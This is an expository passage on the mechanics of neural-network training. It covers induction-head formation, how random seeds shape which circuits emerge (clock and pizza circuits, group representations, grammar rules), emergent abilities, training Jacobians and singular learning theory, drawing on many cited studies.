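Direct measurements of how far the weights move also support that reading. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 20 runs on $x^2+y$ modulo 67. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 epochs, and to about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. When the path became nearly straight, they randomly swapped about 1% of the weights within each layer, rejecting swaps that raised the loss too much. This substantially shortened the delay before generalization, and adding large random noise could have a similar effect. Random disturbances contain no information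 about the correct function, so the speed-up suggests that generalizing solutions aren't hard to find once the weights can move.

Noise could also help by carrying a network over barriers. *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* proposes this for linear networks, where weight decay can create temporary resting states separated by energy barriers. Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against such a barrier in their transformers, but their map represents each network only by its training loss and test accuracy. Two regions can look connected on that map even if no easy path joins them in weight space.

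## Induction heads: a circuit assembled during training

Language models form a circuit of attention heads that continues repeated text, and researchers have closely followed how it develops. At each position in a text, an attention head scores that position and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from those positions according to the weights.

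### How the circuit works

Suppose a transformer has read the tokens K, 7, M, 2 and K, and has to predict the next one. An induction head predicts 7, because 7 followed the earlier K. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer:

1. At each position, the previous-token head records which token came just before. The 7 now carries the record "after K", the M carries "after 7" and the 2 carries "after M".
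2. At the final K, the induction head compares K with these records. The record on the 7 matches, so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head copies the 7 to the output, which raises its predicted probability.

The same weights work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training. But each step does little alone, because the comparison has nothing to match without the records, and the copying step brings in a blend of every earlier token unless the comparison finds a match.

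### When the circuit forms

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, each trained once. It counted a head as an induction head if the head performed the matching and copying steps on repeated random tokens. Such heads formed in every standard model with at least two layers, but never in standard one-layer models, which have no earlier layer to supply the records.

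The circuit appeared early, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. In-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text without changing the weights, improved sharply at the same time. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The drop was less than 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 nats after it, when the 500th token typically got about 1.5 times the probability of the 50th. The loss curve also had a bump where it briefly fell faster instead of continuing to level off.

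Individual predictions changed as one would expect from a copying rule. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got much better at completing repeat occurrences of "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strongest for small models. When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could combine each token with the one before it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

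For the largest models, there were no experiments that disabled heads and only about 15 snapshots of each training run. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model both copied random sequences and matched words across translations, so induction heads probably contribute to in-context learning there too. But other circuits that combine several heads may form at the same time and could account for much of the improvement.

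### A sudden drop from gradual growth

The sudden drop in loss might suggest that training stumbled on a rare combination of weights. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, show how gradual changes can produce the same curve. They start with a toy model whose output is the product of three trainable parts. In a version where each part is a single number, the loss is

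$$L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,$$

and gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $bc(1-abc)$. As in the linear network with two weights, each part grows slowly while the others are small. The table shows what happens if all three parts start at 0.1.

| Time | Size of each part | Product | Loss, relative to a product of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
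| 9 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Each part doubles in the first half of training, while the loss falls by only 2%. As with sparse parities, the model makes steady progress that barely shows in the loss. If $b$ and $c$ were already at 1, the loss would fall fastest at the start, with no plateau.

To look for such parts in a real network, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on short sequences of images and labels. Each sequence had two labelled images followed by a new copy of one of them, and the network had to give the copy's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorizing them did not help. Accuracy first stayed at about 50%, because the network had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one was right. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%.

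They repeated the training while clamping parts of the circuit, that is, forcing some internal signals to be correct from the start as the rest of the network learned. These runs used a single induction head.

| Clamped from the start | Behaviour of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar plateau and fall |
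| The whole previous-token step | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Nearly smooth fall |
| Previous-token step and matching | Smooth fall |

The plateau largely disappeared only when a single step was left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop probably comes from three parts that are each learned smoothly but depend on one another: the previous-token step, matching and copying.

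In the full network, several induction heads also grew stronger at different times, and their contributions added up. With only the strongest of the eight second-layer heads active, accuracy was about 98%. It stayed at about 98% with only that head disabled, because the weaker heads together could replace it. Disabling any other single head had almost no effect, so only disabling heads one at a time would have missed most of the circuit.

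No particular head was essential to training either. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one second-layer head to operate throughout training, the network still learned the task, though somewhat more slowly, whichever of the eight heads they chose. The extra heads therefore sped up learning, much as extra neurons did in the parity experiments.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, gives a related explanation based on how attention turns scores into weights. Suppose a head attends to 16 positions, and the correct one has score $s$ while the others have score zero. The correct position's weight is $e^s/(e^s+15)$, which is 6% at $s=0$, 33% at $s=2$, 78% at $s=4$ and 96% at $s=6$. Even if the score grows steadily, the weight rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. An induction circuit nests one such curve inside another, because the second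 layer's scores depend on what the first layer retrieved.

Reddy reduced the circuit to two adjustable attention strengths, followed by an ordinary classifier. This small model reproduced the abrupt learning of a two-layer transformer. The transformer also had a slow early phase, in which it learned to guess among the eight labels present in the sequence instead of all 32. At the same time, its second layer began attending to labels in general. The small model still learned abruptly when Reddy removed that ability, which had looked like a necessary first step.

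### The first signal

The toy model is misleading about training from zero. If all three of its parts start at exactly zero, every gradient is zero and training never begins. A transformer can start from zero because an attention head with zero weights still averages all the positions it can see.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, use this fact to explain how training reaches the whole circuit. They study a simplified two-layer transformer that reads $N$ pairs of items and labels, then has to give the label for one of the items again. All its trainable weights start at zero, and the circuit forms in a fixed order:

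1. Copying comes first. The average that reaches the output contains the correct label, diluted among all the other tokens, so passing on the labels in this average already lowers the loss a little.
2. Matching comes second. The first layer's average gives each label a faint record of its own item. With four pairs, for example, the second item makes up 1/4 of the average at its own label, 1/6 at the third label and 1/8 at the fourth. The strongest trace is at the correct label, so the second layer can begin to find it.
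3. The previous-token step comes last. Once matching and copying work, sharpening the records greatly improves the answer, and this part grows quickly.

The faint record gives gradient descent a direction to follow before any previous-token head exists. Longer contexts dilute it, so learning to copy takes time proportional to $N$, and forming the whole circuit takes time proportional to $N^2$. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports nearly the same exponent in experiments on a similar task. The time grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs would multiply the time by about 4.8, compared with 4 in the theory.

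All the weights start at zero, so no circuit exists by chance at initialization for training to find. Muşat and colleagues proved that their model's weights can move in only 19 independent directions, and training needed just three to build the circuit. However, the result depends on exact gradients over all possible data and on a convenient architecture in which attention layers pass on information unchanged. The proof of the order and timing also assumes that the weights can change only in those three directions.

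### Timing, chance and rarity

In real language models, the circuit forms at a fairly predictable time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. If $B$ is the number of texts in a batch and $C$ is their length in tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

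$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}}$$

training steps. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per batch, that is about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, it is about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. The number of parameters made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues also trained six configurations with three random seeds each, and the timing varied little between seeds.

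This regularity is evidence against the circuit arising by luck. If each training step had the same small chance of producing it, the standard deviation of the waiting time across runs would be about as large as the mean. Three seeds are too few to rule out rare failures, but they make such a large spread unlikely.

The starting weights can still determine which heads form the circuit. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can build an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) varied two starting values in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a later paper from the same group as the zero-start theory, and found that each circuit won in a different range. A circuit's success could also depend on the starting values of parts it didn't use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 also needed a large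 starting value in a part used only by the circuit in layers 2 and 3, probably because the circuit in layers 2 and 3 held back the one in layers 1 and 3.

None of these studies measured how often untrained transformers contain a complete or partial induction circuit, so its rarity is an inference, though a reasonable one. The usual test gives the model the same 50 random tokens twice and measures how much attention a head puts on the correct earlier position. A head that spreads its attention evenly would put about 1.4% there, while three induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model put 75% to 94% there. The models that Aoyama and colleagues trained scored near zero until the circuit began to form.

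A measured frequency would depend on the test, though. Aoyama and colleagues calculated that in a context of only four tokens, a head would need to put 72% of its weight on the correct token before chance became an unlikely explanation. A loose enough definition of a partial circuit would also include the faint records that plain averaging produces in almost any untrained transformer.

### Which data produce the circuit

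The training data can determine whether the circuit forms at all, even when the architecture and initialization distribution stay the same. Copying is useful only if a token's earlier continuation predicts its next one. Aoyama and colleagues generated training text and controlled how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it again. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were reappearances and the earlier continuation recurred 90% of the time. They didn't form when 90% of tokens were reappearances and the earlier continuation recurred 10% of the time, although the total number of repeated pairs was the same.

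The circuit also competes with in-weights learning, in which the network memorizes associations in its weights. Stephanie Chan's group had found that some features of natural language favour learning from context, and Reddy reproduced these results in a two-layer network. In-context learning increased and in-weights learning decreased when there were more classes to memorize, when examples of the same class varied more, and when the same class appeared several times in one sequence (burstiness).

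Reddy found an exception when class frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the nth most common class appears 1/n as often as the most common one. In that case, the network memorized the common classes and used the context to classify the rare ones.

Musat and colleagues proved in 2026 how memorization slows the circuit's growth. In their two-layer model, the network first memorizes the usual partner of each common token. The examples this solves then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. If $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens that the network can't memorize, and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual partner, the induction circuit's gradient shrinks to a fraction

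$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of its original size. If $f_r$ is 20% and $f_v$ is 10%, 28% of the gradient remains. If both are 1%, only about 2% remains, so the circuit should form much later. Burstiness has the opposite effect. In long contexts with many irrelevant pairs, showing the relevant pair twice doubles the gradient.

### In-context learning can fade

A circuit that forms early may not last. Earlier work by Singh's group found that in-context learning can appear and then disappear if training continues long enough, and Singh and colleagues cite this finding as a motivation for their clamping experiments. They suggest that this loss can happen when a task has several competing solutions, such as reading a label from the context or remembering it.

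Regularization, such as weight decay, may cause a network to lose in-context learning. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) explains the loss this way in a one-layer model. This would resemble grokking in reverse, with regularization favouring memorization. Reddy trained with plain SGD and found that once the network had learned to use the context, in-weights learning stopped, because almost no loss remained to drive it.

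The data should then determine whether the induction circuit can fade. If every example has a fixed answer that the network can memorize, the network can lose the circuit without raising the training loss. If labels change from one sequence to the next, or new tokens keep appearing, losing the circuit would raise the loss, and gradient descent would tend to restore it. For tasks that memorization can solve, the share of trained networks that use in-context learning may therefore depend on when training stops.

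## Which structures appear in every run and which depend on the seed

A random seed is a number that fixes a computer's random choices, usually including a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Training the same network from many seeds and counting the outcomes gives a direct estimate of the optimiser probability, which is the chance that training produces a given function or circuit. Training reliably produces a structure if it is missing from random networks but present in nearly every trained one. When only some trained networks have the structure, whether it appears depends on the starting weights, the data order or other randomness in training.

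Rare outcomes take many runs to find. If a structure appears in 1% of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $0.99^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298,$$

so about 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the structure at least once. The table shows how common a structure can be and still have a 5% chance of appearing in none of the runs.

| Number of runs | Frequency of a structure that all runs miss 5% of the time |
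|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% |

A structure found in all ten training runs could still be absent from about a quarter of runs with other seeds, so ten runs can't establish that it appears with every seed.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that compute the same function can use different circuits. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found a circuit that places each number on a circle and adds the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this circuit the clock and describes an alternative, the pizza, in very similar networks.

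The clock multiplies the coordinates of the two points on the circle. The pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum $a+b$. ReLU units can identify that line using absolute values, without multiplying anything. The two circuits give each possible answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{clock: }\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

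The extra factor is the average point's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre although their sums differ, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish the sums using a single circle. With the modulus of 59 that Zhong and colleagues used, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to 0.03. Networks compensate by using several circles. In one network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

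Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with fixed, uniform attention in varying proportions to see which settings favour each circuit. Ordinary attention can multiply signals, which the clock requires. The clock dominated when most of the attention was ordinary, and the pizza dominated when most of it was fixed. In wider networks, the clock dominated only with a larger share of ordinary attention, probably because extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may use both circuits.

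Among one-layer networks that answered every held-out pair correctly, only 34.31% passed a strict test for circular arrangements of the numbers. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. These percentages average over many widths and attention settings, so they aren't the probability that the optimiser finds a circular arrangement under any single training recipe.

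### Circuits for other group operations

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, a rule for combining the elements of certain mathematical sets. Another is rearranging five objects twice in a row. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and the task is to name the one that has the same effect as the two together. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, describe an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses a representation $\rho$, which assigns each element a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements:

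1. Convert the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each answer $c$ by multiplying $\rho(ab)$ by the matrix that reverses $c$ and adding up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when $c=ab$.

Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in every network they examined, across seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each. But a group has several representations, just as modular addition has several frequencies, and which representations the networks used varied between seeds.

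Among 50 networks trained on the rearrangement task, the most commonly learned representations were the "sign", which records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Three others appeared less often. A six-dimensional one never appeared, though with only 50 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 6%.

Simpler representations tended to appear more often and earlier, with exceptions. Networks learned the standard representation more often than a variant of the same size that performs better for the same total weight size. So circuit efficiency, which Varma and colleagues used to explain why generalizing circuits replace memorization, doesn't fully determine which generalizing circuit a network learns.

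### Rules that agree on the training data

Different seeds can also produce models that compute different functions but look the same on ordinary tests. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit all the training questions, and they can be told apart only with test sentences like this one, where the first auxiliary isn't the main one.

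Every network did perfectly on ordinary test questions. Their performance on the special sentences depended on a second set of training examples, statements that the network only had to copy. The networks failed to learn the correct rule with all 50 seeds when none of these statements contained a clause that interrupts the main one, such as "who doesn't sing", but learned it with most seeds when every statement contained one. With a mixture, such as 10% without interrupting clauses, the runs that settled ended near either 100% or 0% accuracy on the special sentences, while others kept fluctuating throughout training.

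Variety in sentence structure also mattered. When all the copied statements had interrupting clauses but there were fewer than five distinct structures among them, networks memorized those structures. With five to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with at least 50, networks reliably learned the correct rule. The data therefore affect both which rule networks are more likely to learn and how much the seed matters.

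In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found similar clusters in 270 transformers that classified strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other also requiring proper nesting. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones learned either, depending on their settings and seed. Some one-layer networks judged unfamiliar strings, but not familiar ones, by their first symbol alone. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early in training had survived.

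### Two-peaked outcomes and sudden abilities

When runs either succeed or fail, a gradual change in the probability of success can look like the sudden appearance of an ability. For example, if successful runs score 80% on a task and failed runs score zero, scores can jump from zero to 80% between one model size and the next, even though the probability of success rises only gradually as models grow.

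| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 55% | 44% | 80% |
| 5 | 70% | 56% | 80% |
| 6 | 90% | 72% | 80% |

The average over many runs rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 80%. Researchers often train only one model of each size, so they are likely to see a jump. An average of two or three runs can jump as well.

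Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit ones, with 200 seeds at each model size. The most common accuracy rose abruptly with size, while the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually. There was also a threshold size below which no run succeeded. A group of successful runs appeared suddenly at that size, but successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes.

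Another experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the models on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They did this 80 times for each proportion of questions. With 5% questions, most copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, some still scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. A model three times as large had no group of copies scoring near zero at 10%. The copies of each model shared most of their starting weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much models trained entirely from scratch would vary.

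Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they measured loss rather than accuracy on MMLU, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't create them. The distribution of the models' losses on the training text had only one peak, so you can't tell which group a model belongs to from a normal-looking training curve.

### When the seed matters less

Much of the variation in test accuracy between seeds does not reflect differences in network quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. The best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy, but the quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Nearly all the variation therefore came from the limited number of test images. This did not hold when the test images differed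 systematically from the training images, and seeds mattered under the same condition in the grammar experiments.

Language models show a similar mix of consistency and variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy, internal representations of grammar and the timing of learning phases were mostly consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were clear outliers, with sudden rises in loss and lower final accuracy. Models began to improve on the test questions around step 1,000, about when induction heads usually form, but van der Wal and colleagues didn't check each run for them.

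Individual answers varied much more. Models of the same size with different seeds scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For a question with four equally popular answers, a score of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### Starting weights or data order?

The PolyPythias seeds changed the starting weights and the data order together. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained image generators while varying one source of randomness at a time to separate such effects. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones.

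| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Starting weights, data order and training noise | 0.438 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 |
| Starting weights only | 0.294 |
| Data order only | 0.221 |
| Hardware rounding only | 0.047 |

The squared deviations from the three main sources add up to 29% more than the square of the first figure. The two would be equal if the sources acted independently, so it makes no sense to assign each source a fixed share of the variation.

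*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) paired every choice of random weights for a language model's final layer with every data order. On one task, varying the weights and the data order separately gave standard deviations of 0.066 and 0.067, nearly as large as the 0.069 from varying both. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues also found the two about equally influential, and changing either could completely alter how a network treated unfamiliar strings.

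The overlap probably arises because, as Kwok and colleagues found, changing even a single weight early in training can send a run to a different low-loss region. So if two starting points lead to different circuits, the starting weights didn't necessarily make either circuit more likely. A better test is to keep the starting weights fixed and vary everything else. The start determines the circuit if one start always leads to a clock and another always to a pizza, but not if both starts lead to each circuit equally often.

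Starting weights leave lasting traces in some language models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied how a teacher model can pass on a preference, such as a favourite animal, to a student model through training data that consists only of numbers. They measured how often the student's preference was stronger than every control model's. For Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student began as the same pretrained model, 47% when they shared only their original starting weights, 16% when they shared only the data order and 19% when they shared neither. OLMo models didn't show the same advantage from shared starting weights. Their rate was 37% with the same starting weights and different training text, and 48% with different starting weights and the same text.

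*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that data order may have a slightly larger effect than starting weights on which kinds of text contribute most to learning. But that comparison relies on published Pythia models that supposedly differ only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues report that these models share both starting weights and data order. If so, the similarity between the models is not evidence about the effect of starting weights.

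### How training changes small differences

For a small network, researchers can calculate what happens to a slight change in the starting weights. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, treat training as a function that turns starting weights $\theta_0$ into final weights $\theta_T$. The training Jacobian is the matrix of its slopes:

$$J=\frac{\partial\theta_T}{\partial\theta_0}.$$

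A small change $\delta$ in the starting weights changes the final weights by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the final weights with respect to the starting weights. For example, if the loss is $\frac12h\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$, gradient descent with very small steps multiplies any initial difference in $\theta$ by $e^{-ht}$ after time $t$. At $t=5$, the difference shrinks to 0.7% of its original size if $h=1$, stays the same if $h=0$ and grows 148-fold if $h=-1$.

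Belrose and Scherlis studied a network with 4,810 weights that classified small images of digits. They found that training magnified differences between initial weights along about 500 directions in weight space, shrank them along about 750 and left them almost exactly the same along about 3,000. They call this last group of directions the bulk.

Moving the trained weights along bulk directions barely changed how the network classified ordinary test images, but it did change the network's output on random noise and on digits with inverted colours. The bulk was similar across seeds and even with shuffled training labels, but it almost disappeared when the training images were random noise. The structure of the inputs therefore seems to determine which directions training leaves alone.

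The trained weights should still roughly follow the initialization distribution along bulk directions. A behaviour that depended only on those directions would be about as rare after training as before, and whether a network had it would depend on the seed. Rarity at initialization may therefore be most informative about behaviour on inputs very unlike the training data.

The Jacobian describes only small changes around one starting point, so it can't be used to predict which of two distant circuits a network will learn. Training also left most directions nearly unchanged in a larger network with 61,706 weights, but Belrose and Scherlis could calculate only the amounts of stretching, not the directions. Weight decay should gradually erase the initial values left along such directions, even though they have no effect on the training loss. In the parentheses experiment, the first-symbol rule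 survived only in networks trained without weight decay.

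## Singular learning theory: when a small region wins

The bulk directions that Belrose and Scherlis found, which barely affect a network's answers to ordinary images, add to the volume around a solution. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes this effect mathematically and relates it to how Bayesian sampling divides probability between regions of weight space. The theory implies that, as the training set grows, a tiny region can come to hold more probability than a vastly larger one by fitting the data slightly better. How well this theory of Bayesian sampling describes SGD is still an open question.

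### Why curvature misstates volume

Many changes to a network's weights leave its function unchanged. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one can rise while the other falls by the same amount. Statisticians call a model with this kind of freedom singular.

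The usual way to estimate the volume around a solution treats the loss as a bowl. If the loss rises as $\frac12h_iw_i^2$ in each of $d$ directions, the volume of weight settings within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss is proportional to

$$\frac{\epsilon^{d/2}}{\sqrt{h_1h_2\cdots h_d}}.$$

If any of the curvatures $h_i$ is zero, this formula gives an infinite volume. Counting the directions with zero curvature doesn't solve the problem. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the curvature at the solution is zero both in a direction where the loss rises as $w^4$ and in one where it never rises.

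### The volume law

Watanabe proved a more general law, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted to the neighbourhood of a single solution $w^*$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\epsilon)\sim c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

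The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by about $2^\lambda$, so a lower LLC means the volume shrinks more slowly and the solution is more degenerate. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that adds a logarithmic correction when above 1, and $c$ is a constant. For a bowl, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. In a singular model it is usually lower, so $2\lambda$ is a kind of effective number of weights.

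The table shows four losses with two weights, each restricted to values between $-1$ and 1. The total area is 4.

| Loss | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Area with loss below $10^{-4}$ | Area with loss below $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| $w_1^2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

The last two losses both have zero curvature in every direction at the origin, but their volumes shrink at different rates. The second and third have the same LLC, but the third has more volume because of its higher multiplicity.

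The LLC also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For the last loss in the table, a small neighbourhood of the point $w_1=0$, $w_2=1$ has an LLC of 1/2, but one large enough to include the origin has an LLC of 1/4. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that enlarging a neighbourhood can never raise its LLC, because that LLC is the lowest of any point inside. The LLC also leaves out $c$, so two solutions with the same LLC can have very different volumes at a fixed tolerance. Scherlis and Belrose's local volume estimates measure the volume at a fixed tolerance.

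### Free energy and a worked case

Suppose the loss $L$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct answers. A network with loss $L$ then gives the correct answers to all $n$ training examples a combined probability of $e^{-nL}$. Bayesian sampling weights each network by this probability and by its prior density. Guess and Check, used in the earlier comparisons, discards every network that makes a mistake, whereas this method keeps imperfect networks but gives them less weight.

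Most of a region's total weight comes from networks within about $1/n$ of its lowest loss, because an extra loss of $1/n$ reduces a network's weight only by a factor of $e$. By the volume law, those networks have a volume proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Multiplying this by $e^{-nL}$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\text{constant}.$$

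The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The first two terms dominate when $n$ is large.

Suppose region A has a lowest loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, while region B has a lowest loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 50. Keeping only the first two terms gives these values:

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable region |
|---|---|---|---|
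| 1,000 | 135 | 395 | A, by a factor of $10^{113}$ |
| 8,000 | 845 | 849 | A, by a factor of 83 |
| 8,200 | 865 | 861 | B, by a factor of 87 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 961 | B, by a factor of $10^{37}$ |

B overtakes A at about 8,100 examples. At that point, the part of B within $1/n$ of its lowest loss has about $10^{176}$ times less volume than the corresponding part of A, but each network there assigns the data about $e^{405} \approx 10^{176}$ times as much probability, so the two factors balance. A sudden switch like this is called a Bayesian phase transition. With enough data, a small region that fits better can therefore dominate, however much smaller its volume is.

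If the two regions had the same loss, A would always win, and its lead would grow as $n^{45}$. The lead grows because more data rule out a larger share of the functions in B than in A, which is consistent with the rule that data can't change the odds between two functions that both fit. Cullen and colleagues restate a related result of Watanabe's, that the expected error of Bayesian predictions is about $\lambda/n$. At equal loss, the more degenerate solution should therefore also generalize better.

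In all these formulas, $n$ is the number of training examples, not training time. A Bayesian phase transition is a change in the posterior as the training set grows, whereas an SGD run usually keeps the same training set and changes the weights. The derivation therefore doesn't imply that SGD will visit A first and B later.

### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) compares the two kinds of transition in a network small enough for exact calculations. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. Only one input is active at a time, so the network can store more inputs than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. It represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in many of the solutions and plateaus, the arrows point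 to the corners of a regular polygon.

A hexagon represents all six inputs and has a loss of 0.048. The network has 18 weights, and rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that do and gives an LLC of 17/2, or 8.5. A pentagon leaves out one input and has a higher loss, 0.069. Small changes to that input's arrow and threshold don't affect the loss, which frees three more weights and lowers the LLC to 7.

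The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior switches from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. When Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled the posterior for training sets of different sizes, it switched between 600 and 700. Their method for classifying the samples became unreliable below 400 examples, so they gave little weight to the comparison in that range.

SGD behaved similarly in some ways. Its loss stayed flat near the same polygons, then dropped as the arrows rearranged, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop. But Chen, Lau and colleagues never saw SGD move from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though they trained on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour hexagons. They suggest the move might be possible but unlikely at any given step. Barriers between regions can also mean that a Bayesian transition has no SGD counterpart.

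They therefore propose that each transition SGD makes has a Bayesian counterpart, but they do not propose the converse. Their analysis supported this for most of the observed transitions and was inconclusive for two. The experiments also give little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce each polygon, because no run started from the usual random weights. One set of runs started close to a square, to make transitions easier to see, and the other started from posterior samples for a training set of 100 examples.

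### How researchers estimate the LLC

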